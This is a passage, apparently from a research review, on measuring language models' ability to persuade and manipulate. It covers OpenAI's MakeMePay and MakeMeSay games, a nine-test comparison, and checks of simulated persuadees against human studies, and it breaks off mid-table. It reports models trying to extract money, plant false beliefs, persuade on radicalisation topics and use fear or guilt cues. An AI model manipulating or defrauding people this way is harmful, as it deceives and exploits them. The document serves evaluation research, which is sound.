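
Games like these give stable results only after many repetitions. OpenAI ran 1,000 conversations per comparison in MakeMePay and 32 games per codeword in MakeMeSay. The UK AI Security Institute's *Make Me Pay* is an open version that works with any company's models, and the institute has a matching version of MakeMeSay. A trial of the institute's MakeMeSay, with 20 codewords played once each, gave a win rate of 35%, close to the 30% OpenAI had published for GPT-4o. But seven wins in 20 games is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 59%, a range that also includes the 40% OpenAI reported for its stronger model, o1.

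Seven of the nine automated tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted use a simulated persuadee.

| Test | What the persuader tries to do | Length | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce Meat | Get a person to eat less meat | 5 rounds | Change in the persuadee's stated intentions |
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a social or political claim | 7 messages | Change in the persuadee's rating |
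| False Claim | Make the persuadee believe a false answer | 1 paragraph | Share of replies that give the false answer |
| Benign Request | Get a reluctant person to agree to something harmless | Up to 10 turns | A judge model's rating of the attempt |
| MakeMePay | Talk the persuadee out of its money | Up to 10 turns | Average dollars handed over |
| MakeMeSay | Get the persuadee to say a codeword | 15 rounds | Share of games won |
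| Mislead Debate | Argue for a wrong answer in a three-way debate | 2 rounds | Shift in the other two debaters' answers |

### Choosing the model that plays the persuadee

In three of these tests, the original researchers had each model play its own persuadee. A new model that argues better than its predecessor may also resist better, so its score against itself could stay the same or fall even if it is more dangerous to savers. Dementaviciute and colleagues avoided this by using GPT-4.1 mini as the persuadee throughout. They also fixed its exact version, because scores from before and after a product update would be impossible to compare.

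Even a fixed persuadee can give in to almost everyone. The strongest persuaders then all score near the top of the scale, so the test can't distinguish them. A persuadee that never gives in causes the same problem at the bottom of the scale.

Scores against different persuadees aren't comparable either. GPT-4.5 won 72% of its MakeMeSay games against GPT-4o, while xAI's Grok 4 won 13% against Grok 3 Mini. GPT-4.5 may be better than Grok 4 at this kind of manipulation, Grok 3 Mini may be harder to trick than GPT-4o, or both may be true.

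### Persona and resistance

Language models can be very agreeable persuadees unless the researcher tells them to resist. In Benign Request, the persuadee takes on one of five personalities, such as resilient, anxious or averse to conflict. The original researchers' code also included an instruction to resist, but the prompt printed in their paper omitted it. When Dementaviciute and colleagues ran the test without that instruction, the persuadee accepted almost every request. A researcher who rebuilt the test from the paper alone could easily have concluded that every model was highly persuasive.

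A simulated persuadee's acceptance rate depends heavily on a sentence or two in its instructions. A researcher can adjust that wording until the persuaders' scores spread out, which makes the persuaders easier to rank. But if a small change in wording moves the acceptance rate from 95% to 40%, neither figure is an estimate of how many real people would agree.

For the pension case, the researcher would do better to base the personas on the description of the target audience than on a word like "cautious", which leaves the behavior of a cautious person up to the model's assumptions. The personas could then vary in the same characteristics, and in the same proportions, as the target audience. This makes the mix of personas more realistic, though each one may still respond unrealistically.

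### Turns and stopping rules

A longer conversation gives the persuader time to discover objections and answer them. But a simulated persuadee reads every message in full and never gets bored, unlike most people. Benign Request ends when the persuadee accepts, after four rejections or after ten turns, though a real saver might close the window after refusing once.

Stopping rules can also favour one strategy over another. Dementaviciute and colleagues' version of MakeMePay ends at the first donation, so a persuader that gets $3 can't then ask for the other $97. A real fraudster may want the small payment mainly because it makes the next one easier to get.

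Even a limit on message length can change the results. In Mislead Debate, Dementaviciute and colleagues capped each message at 512 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which cut some arguments short. When they removed the cap, the test became more reliable but ranked the models very differently, with a correlation of only 0.21 between the two rankings.

### Deciding what counts as success

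The simplest way to measure persuasion is to ask the persuadee. In Subjective Opinion, the persuadee rates its support for a claim from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation, and the score is the change in rating divided by the largest change possible in that direction. A model's rating may reflect only a tendency to agree with whatever it has just read, which would resemble a demand effect in a crowdworker.

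Counting an action avoids relying on the persuadee's account of its own beliefs, but the researcher still has to choose what to count. In OpenAI's MakeMePay results, GPT-4.5 received a payment in 57% of conversations, more than any other model, but a model built for OpenAI's deep research tool raised the most money, 21% of the total available. GPT-4.5 had often asked for "just $2 or $3". At $3 each, its 570 payments would have totaled $1,710, while the deep research model raised about $21,000. GPT-4.5 is therefore the more dangerous model if the worry is how many people a fraudster can take money from, but not if it is how much they lose.

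A judge model, a language model that grades the conversation, can score outcomes that no simple rule captures. The judge in Benign Request rates the persuader's effectiveness from 1 to 5. The persuadee's decision doesn't affect the score, so a persuader can score highly even if the persuadee refuses. Such ratings also depend more on which model is the judge than simpler judgments do. When Dementaviciute and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge, the new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.73. In MakeMeSay, where the judge only has to decide whether the persuadee identified the codeword, the correlation was 0.99.

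Whichever measure they use, researchers can run the same persuadee through a neutral conversation and subtract that score from the persuasion score. The neutral score would show how much the persuadee drifts or gives away without any persuasion, and the extra conversation costs very little to simulate.

### Whether developers still report the games

OpenAI's persuasion tests no longer have a formal role in its release decisions. When it published the GPT-4.5 results, the company said it was reconsidering its approach because real influence operations often rely on repeated exposure or emotional dependence. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI announced that it was removing persuasion from the framework that sets its conditions for releasing a model. It said it would handle the risk through its Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of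 misuse. Some critics objected, according to Fortune (2025). The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions no persuasion test, though it may not list every test the company ran.

xAI went on reporting MakeMeSay for longer. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives a win rate of 0.00 for Grok 4.1, and in April 2026 xAI reported 0.08 for Grok 4.20. The contents list of xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published in August, includes no test of persuasion or manipulation.

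xAI called MakeMeSay "a particularly simple manipulation benchmark" and took Grok 4.20's poor result as a sign that the model poses no significant persuasion risk. That would be reasonable if the game were an easy version of the task xAI is worried about, which is changing people's beliefs on a large scale. But a persuadee that says "crate" hasn't changed its mind about anything or given anything up. A model could be bad at this game and very good at selling a pension. TakeOverBench's *Persuasion & manipulation*, a public tracker that uses MakeMeSay, cautions that persuading models may differ in kind from persuading people, and explains that it chose the game mainly because OpenAI had adopted it.

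### Nine tests on the same fifteen models

If all these tests measured one general ability to persuade, they should rank models in roughly the same order, despite their different designs. Dementaviciute and colleagues checked this with fifteen models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Two of the nine tests have no persuadee. In one, a judge model compares written arguments, and in the other, a program trained on human judgements scores texts that the models have rewritten to be more persuasive.

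When there are no ties, the formula for Spearman's correlation, their measure of agreement, is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models. Suppose two tests rank five models as follows.

| Model | Rank in test 1 | Rank in test 2 | Difference | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
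| C | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 14, so the correlation is 1 − 84 ÷ 120 = 0.3. The tests put 4 of the 10 pairs of models in opposite orders, and two unrelated rankings would do so for 5 on average. A developer checking which of two models is more persuasive would therefore often get a different answer from each test.

The real tests agreed with each other slightly less than this, averaging 0.25 when Mislead Debate, which was unreliable, is excluded. The most similar pair reached only 0.73.

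Chance explains little of the disagreement among the eight tests, which don't all measure the same thing. When Dementaviciute and colleagues split each test's items into random halves, the two halves ranked the models very similarly, with reliabilities between 0.82 and 0.99. Correcting for the remaining noise raised the average correlation between tests only to 0.29.

Most of the agreement came from the weaker models, which nearly every test ranked near the bottom. The average correlation was 0.35 among the ten models that the researchers ran on their own machines and 0.00 among the five frontier models. With so few frontier models, a different five might have given another figure. But the EU's Code of Practice targets the most capable models, and in this study their ranking depended largely on the choice of test.

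General capability accounts for some of the agreement between tests. Dementaviciute and colleagues gave the models two standard benchmarks, one of knowledge and reasoning and one of following instructions, and combined the results into a capability score. The Subjective Opinion ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with that score, so the researchers learned little about persuasion from it that an ordinary benchmark wouldn't have shown. After they removed the part of each ranking that capability could predict, the average agreement between tests fell from 0.25 to 0.15.

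Agreement between tests also seemed to depend on whether they called for honest persuasion or manipulation. The five tests that can be passed with honest arguments correlated with one another at 0.56 on average, while the three that require manipulation (False Claim and OpenAI's two games) correlated at 0.03. The pattern is only suggestive, because Dementaviciute and colleagues tried 18 ways of grouping the eight tests and none remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of attempts.

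### When a low score means the model refused

Claude Fable 5.1 came first or second on four of the five honest tests and last or second to last on all three manipulation tests. It refused every game of MakeMeSay and nearly every conversation in MakeMePay, and Dementaviciute and colleagues scored each refusal as zero. Someone who saw only the manipulation scores might think the model couldn't persuade anyone.

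Leaving out refused and empty attempts raised the average agreement from 0.25 to 0.34. But this doesn't correct for models that accept the task and then don't do it. In False Claim, the persuader has to write a paragraph of misleading evidence for a wrong answer. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it.

The score in this test is roughly the product of willingness and ability:

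score = share of paragraphs that support the false claim × success rate of those paragraphs

GPT-5.6 Sol supported the false claim in about 36% of its paragraphs, and 91% of those succeeded, which gives a score of about 33%. The most willing model supported the claim in 88% of its paragraphs. If those had succeeded at the median rate of 63%, it would have scored about 55% and ranked well above GPT-5.6 Sol, even though its supporting paragraphs were less persuasive.

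When Dementaviciute and colleagues scored only the paragraphs that supported the false claim, the models that declined most often now tended to rank as the most persuasive. False Claim's average correlation with the other reliable tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38.

This correction has its own weakness, similar to the one that arises when researchers exclude participants after a conversation. A model might agree to argue only for claims that are fairly plausible or harmless, and it may also be easier to persuade people of those. Its 91% success rate would then overestimate how well it would do if someone got it to argue for every claim. A fairer comparison would use only the claims that every model agreed to argue for, though there might be few of them.

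The score a developer needs depends on the threat. The score that includes refusals shows how well someone could manipulate people with the released model just by asking it to. The score that excludes refusals is closer to what a criminal could do after bypassing the safeguards, though a developer can measure this more directly by testing a version of the model from before its final safety training.

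The distinction also matters when interpreting Grok 4.1's score of zero on MakeMeSay. xAI had removed safeguards before testing, which makes refusals a less likely explanation, but it didn't report how many games the model refused or lost by saying the codeword itself. Among the fifteen models compared, more capable ones tended to do better at this game (correlation 0.58). A zero from a capable model is odd enough that someone should read the transcripts before concluding that the model lacks the ability.

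*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* describes APE, a test of willingness that scores whether a model tries to persuade a simulated user, not whether the user gives in. The simulated user therefore doesn't need to change its mind realistically. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) used APE on models released in late 2025 in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. Gemini 3 Pro attempted almost everything they asked, including on topics such as radicalisation, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 did so less than 10% of the time. They also report that the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had attempted 35% on the same topics, so willingness can rise from one version to the next. These figures don't measure how persuasive the attempts were.

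### Changing the persona or the model behind it

Reduce Meat has one persona that is easy to persuade and one that is hard. Dementaviciute and colleagues ranked the fifteen models separately for each, and the correlation between the two rankings was −0.30. With only fifteen models and 40 conversations per model in each ranking, that isn't clearly different from zero. But if persuasiveness were a fixed property of a model, the correlation should have been strongly positive.

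Averaging the two personas' scores hides the problem, because the overall ranking depends on how many of each persona the researcher includes. The figures below are invented.

| | Easy persona | Hard persona | Average with 50% hard | Average with 80% hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader A | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Persuader B | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Persuader A beats persuader B if the audience is evenly divided, but loses if most people are hard to persuade. Reduce Meat uses equal numbers of each persona because that makes a tidy experiment, and there is no reason to expect the same split among real meat-eaters. A developer could report each persona's scores separately and weight them by that persona's share of the target audience, as with groups of crowdworkers.

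Replacing the model that played the persuadee made much less difference. Dementaviciute and colleagues reran 20 items from each of two tests with Claude Haiku 4.5 in place of GPT-4.1 mini. The new rankings correlated with the originals at 0.77 in Subjective Opinion and 0.83 in Benign Request. Repeating part of each test with nothing changed gave correlations of 0.85 and 0.72, so switching persuadees changed the rankings about as much as running the test again.

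That is useful evidence that the rankings don't depend on a quirk of GPT-4.1 mini, but it covers only two tests, both of honest persuasion. In Benign Request, the judge model gives the rating, so the persuadee can affect the score only through what it writes. Nobody made the same switch in MakeMePay, where the result depends entirely on whether the persuadee decides to pay.

Two simulated persuadees can also produce similar rankings of persuaders that both differ from the ranking among people. Language models learn from much of the same text, and their developers train them to be helpful and to take every message seriously. Both persuadees might favour a persuader that sends eight well-organised arguments, while a tired saver might stop reading after the second and respond better to a short message about her own situation. Two rankings can correlate at 0.8 with each other while neither correlates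 with the ranking among people. Dementaviciute and colleagues' study compared only its judge of written arguments with human answers. The judge matched 77% of 211 human verdicts, but that test did not include a persuadee.

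## Checking simulated persuadees against people

Researchers can check whether a simulated saver behaves like a real one by giving both the same task and comparing the results. They have done this for hundreds of experiments, but in most of them participants read a short text and answered questions rather than talking to a persuader.

### What to compare

A simulation can get the direction, ranking and size of average effects right and still be wrong about who changed their mind. This error matters if a developer wants to know which savers a chatbot would mislead, though not if they need only the average.

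Errors about individuals can also distort the average effect, as Hullman, Broska and colleagues discuss in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026). Suppose 30% of savers move their money after talking to a chatbot and 20% do so in a comparison group, so the true effect is 10 percentage points. Suppose also that a simulation correctly predicts what 90% of the savers in each group do. If all its errors in the chatbot group are savers wrongly predicted to move their money, and all its errors in the comparison group are savers wrongly predicted to stay put, it will estimate rates of 40% and 10%, tripling the effect to 30 points.

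People don't always repeat their own answers, so the accuracy of individual simulations should also be judged against how consistently people do. In one project that Hullman and colleagues describe, researchers interviewed 1,000 people in depth and built a simulation of each. The simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers (a hypothetical figure), the simulations would have got 68% right. But predicting someone's settled opinions is a different task from predicting whether an argument will change those opinions.

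Researchers can also compare which cues, such as a message's length or its use of evidence, persuade people and simulated persuadees. If real savers respond to evidence and simulated savers respond to length, the two may still agree about which of today's chatbots are more persuasive, because the chatbots that cite more evidence also write more. They would stop agreeing once a developer used the simulation to train a chatbot, since the chatbot could raise its score just by writing longer messages.

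### Predicting the results of survey experiments

The most favourable evidence comes from Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They collected 70 preregistered experiments on nationally representative American samples and asked GPT-4 to simulate how such samples would respond to each text. They calculated each simulated effect as the difference between the average answers in two conditions. Across 476 treatment effects, the simulated and real effects correlated at 0.85, and GPT-4 predicted the real effects at least as well as human forecasters did. The published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants.

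This is strong evidence that a simulation can distinguish effective treatments from ineffective ones across a wide range of topics. It is weaker evidence that a simulation can estimate the size of their effects, because Hullman and colleagues note that GPT-4 overestimated the effects on average.

A simulation might also rank similar persuaders less well than this. Suppose the true effects in the archive have a standard deviation of 8 points, and each simulated effect is the true effect plus a random error. A correlation of 0.85 then implies that the errors have a standard deviation of about 5 points.

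correlation = SD of true effects ÷ √(SD of true effects² + SD of errors²)

across varied treatments: 8 ÷ √(8² + 5²) = 0.85

across similar persuaders: 2 ÷ √(2² + 5²) = 0.37

A developer comparing chatbots whose true effects vary by only 2 points would therefore get a much less reliable ranking from an equally accurate simulation. The ranking would be better if the simulation made similar errors for every chatbot, since shared errors cancel out.

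The predictions were also weaker in two areas that matter for persuasion. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports low correlations for field experiments, which take place outside surveys, and for differences in effect between demographic groups. A researcher who weights simulated personas to match a target audience needs the simulation to get those group differences right.

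Other projects have had moderate success. Yeykelis, Pichai and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication*, tested 133 findings about marketing messages and reproduced 76% of the main effects, or 68% of all effects when they included interactions, in which one factor's effect depends on another. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with 78% accuracy, though their method did worse on experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. How good 78% is depends on how often a simple guess, such as always predicting a positive effect, would have been right.

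Larger models tend to be better at reproducing human results. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested 11 models on nine laboratory experiments. A small version of the Qwen model reproduced three of the nine results, while a version ten times larger reproduced seven. Nearly every model failed to reproduce at least one result, most often that of an experiment on how waiting times affect what people buy.

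### Effects that people didn't show

A persuasion test also has to show when a persuader doesn't work. In the largest check of this, Cui and colleagues (2025) repeated 156 published psychology and management studies with language models. Hullman and colleagues report that the models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, with statistically significant results in the same direction. But the models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

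If one model had both of those rates, its significant results would not help a researcher tell whether people show an effect. Suppose a researcher simulates 100 possible effects, of which people show 50. The model would produce significant results for about 40 of the 50 effects that people show and about 41 of the 50 that they don't. The two rates are the highest across several models and may not belong to the same one, so the real situation may be better.

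Some of the apparent false alarms may also be real effects that the original studies were too small to detect. But simulations tend to produce statistically significant results because simulated answers usually vary less than people's. Suppose a message raises ratings by 5 points on a 0 to 100 scale. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 25, researchers need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If simulated ratings have a standard deviation of 10, they need only about 63 simulated people in each group. Because simulated answers are cheap, researchers often collect far more than that, which makes even a trivial difference significant.

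The correlation between simulated and human effect sizes was also lower than in Hewitt and colleagues' archive, at about 0.5. This may be because many published studies are small, so their estimates are noisy and even a perfect simulation wouldn't match them closely. Noise is less likely to explain why the models reproduced 77% of main effects overall but only 42% in studies of socially sensitive topics such as race and gender.

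A developer can test a simulated persuadee for false alarms by showing it messages known not to persuade people. If those messages also persuade it, its response to a new chatbot is no evidence that the chatbot is dangerous. The developer would need a range of such messages, because a simulated persuadee might reject a clumsy appeal but accept a fluent one that failed to persuade real people.

### Studies the model has already seen

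A model trained on text about an experiment may repeat the published result instead of simulating how people would respond. This is called memorisation, and it makes a simulation look more accurate on old experiments than it would be on new ones.

Hewitt and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 could have memorised the results. Its predictions stayed accurate for unpublished studies that could not have appeared in its training data, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the correlation of 0.85. Such checks are still rare, according to Hullman and colleagues, and most companies don't disclose what data they trained their largest models on.

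A check also goes out of date. An experiment that was unpublished when OpenAI trained GPT-4 may since have appeared in a journal, and a 2026 model may have been trained on it. To validate a newer model on the same archive, researchers would have to work out again which studies came out after that model's training data ended.

Researchers have also begun to deliberately train models on past experiments. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a model on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. On studies left out of the training, its predicted answers were 26% closer to the real distribution than those of the same model without the extra training. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) describes a model trained partly on 63 of the studies that Cui and colleagues had used to test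 simulations. The extra training may well produce better simulated persuadees, but researchers can no longer use those 63 studies to test that model.

The safest check is a new experiment on people, run after the model's training is complete. Researchers can also list in advance every situation they care about and test a random selection on people. For example, four chatbots, five savings products and three age groups make 60 combinations. If people and simulated savers both complete 20 chosen at random, the average error on those 20 is a fair estimate of the average error across all 60, even if the model has memorised some of them. But if the researchers use the results to improve the prompt, they need a separate random selection to measure the error with the new prompt.

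### Judging individual arguments

All of this evidence concerns average effects. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested whether the same arguments persuade models and people. It used older posts from r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum where users publicly mark replies that changed their view. Each of its 3,016 pairs contained one reply that had been marked this way and one reply to the same post that hadn't. Eight models each played the post's author and judged, one reply at a time, whether it had changed the author's view.

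The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance.

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Half of these replies had won an award, so random guessing would agree with the posters 50% of the time. GPT-5.5, the best of the eight models, agreed with them on 58.9%, for a kappa of (0.589 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.178. GPT-4o mini had the lowest kappa, 0.079, which corresponds to agreement on about 54%.

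The posts and awards have been public for years, so some models may have seen them in training. That would have raised their scores, which makes the low agreement more striking.

Part of the problem is that the models saw only the post and the reply, while the poster also had her own background, values and mood. A kappa of 0.178 shows that a general-purpose model reading someone's post is a poor substitute for asking that person. But Chen, Chen and Li didn't ask other people to predict the same awards, and strangers might not have done much better, so the result doesn't show that the models respond in a less human way than a second person would.

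### Models that accept almost everything

Models with similar kappas made very different kinds of error. The percentages below follow from the error rates that Chen, Chen and Li report.

| Model and role | Accepted, of replies with an award | Accepted, of replies without one | Accepted overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, playing the poster | 38% | 27% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, playing the poster | 57% | 44% | 50% |
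| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, playing the poster | 84% | 75% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, predicting as an observer | 24% | 17% | 20% |

A researcher who used GLM-4.7 as the persuadee would conclude that a third of these replies were persuasive, while one who used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite would conclude that four fifths were.

The last row shows that Gemini's acceptance rate fell from 80% to 20% when the researchers changed the prompt, asking it to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer instead of playing the poster. Its total number of errors hardly changed. All eight models were harder to persuade as observers. Chen, Chen and Li suggest that a model addressed directly is more inclined to agree with whoever is arguing with it.

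Every pair of models agreed with each other more (kappa 0.190 to 0.548) than any model agreed with the posters. This is direct evidence that two simulated persuadees can support each other's results while both differ from people.

### What persuades models and what persuades people

Chen, Chen and Li also compared which features of posts and replies were associated with persuasion in people and in models. The strongest associations were the same for both. People and models were persuaded more often by longer replies and replies with links, and less often when the original post was long or stated its view in absolute terms. The length of the post was much more strongly associated with the models' decisions than with people's.

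People and models differed on some finer points. Replies that used more words absent from the original post were more persuasive to people (an odds ratio of 1.15) but less persuasive to models (0.91). Replies with confident wording were more persuasive to people, but the wording made no clear difference to models. Replies with words such as "we" and "our" were less persuasive to models, but these words made no clear difference to people.

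The paper's abstract also describes models as favouring surface formatting, such as bullet points, but the evidence that they differ from people in this is weak. The odds ratios for formatting were almost identical, at 1.06 for people and 1.05 for models. The models' result was statistically significant and the human result just missed significance, but that doesn't show that the two differ.

Purely emotional replies persuaded people 42% of the time and models 24% of the time on average, but the sample included only about 60 of them (1%). The evidence is better for replies that combined reasoning, emotion and credibility, which numbered about 900. These persuaded people 57% of the time and models 66%.

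If these differences carry over to financial advice, a simulated saver would underrate a fraudster who offers an unexpected new argument with great confidence. It might also overrate one who stays on the saver's topic and cites credentials. The differences are modest, though, and forum members who enjoy arguing may be persuaded by different things than savers are.

### Replies that nobody read

The comparison treats a reply without an award as one that failed to persuade. But the poster may not have read every reply to a busy post, or may already have changed her mind after someone else made the same point. Chen, Chen and Li acknowledge that some posters changed their minds only after further discussion. In all these cases, a model that accepted the reply might be right about its persuasiveness and still be counted as wrong.

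But missing awards can't explain most of the disagreement. If a simulation always predicted correctly whether a reply would persuade the poster if she read it, its kappa would fall to 0.178 only if it disagreed with 41.1% of the labels, all of them among the half without an award. About 82% of the replies without an award would then have to be ones that would have persuaded the poster, which is hard to believe of replies picked at random from an internet argument.

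Models also rejected replies that had won awards, and GLM-4.7 rejected 62% of them. Unread replies can't explain these rejections either, because the posters must have read the replies they gave awards to. Some of the rejections may come from a difference in standards, since the prompt's threshold was at least a substantial change of view, while forum members sometimes give an award for one good point.

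Researchers could reduce the problem by including an unsuccessful reply only if the poster answered it, since an answer suggests she read it. This would leave out replies she read and ignored, and might favour those she most wanted to argue with. A cleaner design would show volunteers a few replies to their own posts, ask for a rating after each, and give models the same replies in the same order.

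### One game with three kinds of persuadee

Unlike a single forum reply, a chatbot can ask questions and adapt. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) studied live conversations, changing the persuadee but keeping the game almost the same. The persuaders were either people or o3, an OpenAI reasoning model.

In each game, the persuadee chooses one of three policy proposals. In one scenario, the proposals affect the safety of language models, the speed of their development, and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects (three for each proposal) and wants the persuadee to choose proposal A. The persuadee knows only some of the effects and starts out preferring proposal C.

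Telling the persuadee everything doesn't work, because she would then prefer B. To win against a perfectly logical persuadee, the persuader has to reveal two particular facts, such as that A speeds up development and C reduces safety, without revealing two others that favour B. The chance of doing this by revealing n facts at random, with repeats allowed, is:

chance of winning = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2 × (6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

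The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the part in brackets is the chance of then including both helpful ones. The result peaks at about 7.5%, with six facts.

The persuader could see what the persuadee knew and valued in half of the conditions, and had to ask or guess in the others. The human persuaders and persuadees were Prolific participants.

| Persuadee | Human persuader, hidden | o3, hidden | Human persuader, visible | o3, visible |
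|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based bot | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| People playing assigned roles | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own values | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

When the persuadee's knowledge and values were hidden, human persuaders were far better than o3 at persuading the bot. When two groups of people took the bot's place, o3 had a higher success rate than human persuaders with both groups, but neither difference was statistically significant. When the information was visible, o3 was significantly better at persuading the bot and both groups of people.

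Human persuaders were 23 points ahead of o3 when the persuadee was a bot and 17 points behind when it was a person playing the role. This 40-point swing is too large to put down to chance. A rough calculation that treats every game as independent gives a 95% interval of about 18 to 62 points. However, the games between human persuaders and the bot came from an earlier study, and the researchers made small changes to the scenarios, so the change of persuadee may not account for the whole swing.

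### Why the bot gave a different answer

The bot told persuaders what it knew or valued only when they asked. It believed every fact it heard, ignored anything else they said, and kept its first choice if two proposals were equally good. A persuader therefore had to ask the right questions and then choose facts carefully. In the hidden condition, human persuaders asked an average of 6.1 questions per game and revealed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 and revealed 5.3. By revealing so many facts, o3 often disclosed the advantages of B.

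People were more cooperative than the bot. They sometimes explained what they cared about without being asked, and they could respond to rhetoric that the bot ignored. In one conversation, o3 tried to change what someone valued by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems. With role-playing people, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per hidden game and still won about half the time.

Moore, Cooper and colleagues also calculated what the bot would have chosen after each conversation with a role-playing person. In the hidden condition, these conversations would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time, whether the persuader was human or o3. Human persuaders succeeded 29% of the time when they actually faced the bot. They had adapted to the persuadee, asking people only 1.6 questions per game. A simulated persuadee can therefore distort a test in two ways, by responding differently to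 the same messages and by changing what the persuader says.

Success in this game also didn't mean talking people into something bad for them. Role-playing persuadees made the same choice as the bot would have in 61% of games, an equally good one in 20%, and a better one in 19%. A test of fraud would need a game in which the persuader's preferred option leaves the persuadee worse off.

### Heavy exclusions

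The results for people come from a minority of the games. In the role-playing experiment, the researchers started with 413 games. They removed 47 unfinished games and 182 in which the persuadee's choice before the conversation didn't match her assigned values, which left 184. In the experiment with people's own values, the same rules reduced 422 games to 146. Only 23 of those involved o3 in the hidden condition and 18 in the visible one, so the 94% success rate in the visible condition is 17 games out of 18.

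Most exclusions were based on the first choice, which came before the conversation, so the persuader can't have influenced them. This avoids the bias of removing people after they have met different persuaders. But the remaining participants had read the table carefully and applied their values correctly, so they were more like the bot than the excluded people were. The gap between the bot and ordinary persuadees may be even larger than the measured gap.

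In the experiment with people's own values, some conclusions also depended on which participants were excluded. The researchers inferred those values from a short survey, so they may have removed people who had good reasons for their choices that the survey didn't capture. When they relaxed the exclusions, o3 kept its advantage over human persuaders in the visible condition, but the difference between o3's results in the hidden and visible conditions was no longer significant.

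These results show the risk of designing a persuadee from a theory of how people ought to decide. They don't show that a language model playing a person would have the same flaw, because the bot used a language model only to classify the persuader's messages. Fixed rules determined its answers and choices. A prompted persona would probably volunteer information and respond to rhetoric, as people did, and so might be too easy to persuade instead of too hard.

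### Language-model personas in live conversations

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compares people and language-model personas more directly, using the same kind of live conversation with both. GPT-5 argued against each Prolific participant's initial view on a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid". In the standard version, participants rated their agreement before the conversation, after each of GPT-5's four messages, and at the end.

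In an analysis of 84 conversations, the ratings of 44 participants barely moved, while those of the other 40 moved a long way early on and then drifted part of the way back. An average would describe neither group well. If half the audience moves by 4 points and half by 44, the average is 24, and a simulation in which everyone moves by 24 points would match that average without matching anyone in the audience.

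The researchers compared two main kinds of simulated persuadee. One was an ordinary language model with a prompt. The other kept a separate numerical record of its beliefs, including related ones such as whether short videos reduce attention span. For each message, a language model split the text into claims, and a formula raised or lowered the relevant beliefs according to each claim's strength and the kind of argument this persuadee responds to. The language model then wrote a reply that fitted the new beliefs.

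A judge model read each conversation and its ratings, then scored how human the persuadee seemed, from 0 to 100. Real people averaged 80.0, the simulated persuadee with a record of its beliefs averaged 81.3, and the ordinary prompted model averaged 64.7. Describing the related beliefs in an ordinary model's prompt didn't help, as it scored 64.2.

The low score is a reason for caution about ordinary personas, which most automated persuasion tests use. The high score is less convincing evidence for the alternative. The judge was GPT-5.4, and a smaller version of the same model processed the messages and wrote the replies in the simulation. The judge may rate simulated people as more realistic when a related model produced them. Even an unbiased judge would be scoring whether the changes in belief look plausible, not whether real people would have changed by the same amount.

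In a stricter comparison, Moore, Goodman and colleagues matched simulated persuadees with real participants who had started with similar beliefs, then compared their final beliefs. This is a fairer standard than perfect prediction if researchers also measure how much the final beliefs of two real people with similar starting beliefs differ. A simulation that differs from a person by 15 points is doing well if another person with the same starting beliefs would also differ by 15.

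The choice of simulated persuadee also changed how leading models ranked as persuaders in the researchers' tests. A naive persuader moved the ordinary prompted model about 8 points in the intended direction, but moved the version with a record of its beliefs about 7 points the other way. Only GPT-5 talked to the human participants, so there is no human ranking to compare with these results. To find out which simulation better matches people, researchers would have to test several persuaders on both people and simulations.

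### Simulated users can change what the persuader does

The persuader may also behave differently with a simulated audience. In their study of Gemini 3 Pro, Akbulut and colleagues had a judge model count replies that used any of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and attacks on an outside group. The judge counted these replies in both the real public policy conversations and synthetic ones in which a language model played the participant.

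| Instructions to the persuader | Replies with a manipulative cue, real participants | Replies with a manipulative cue, simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
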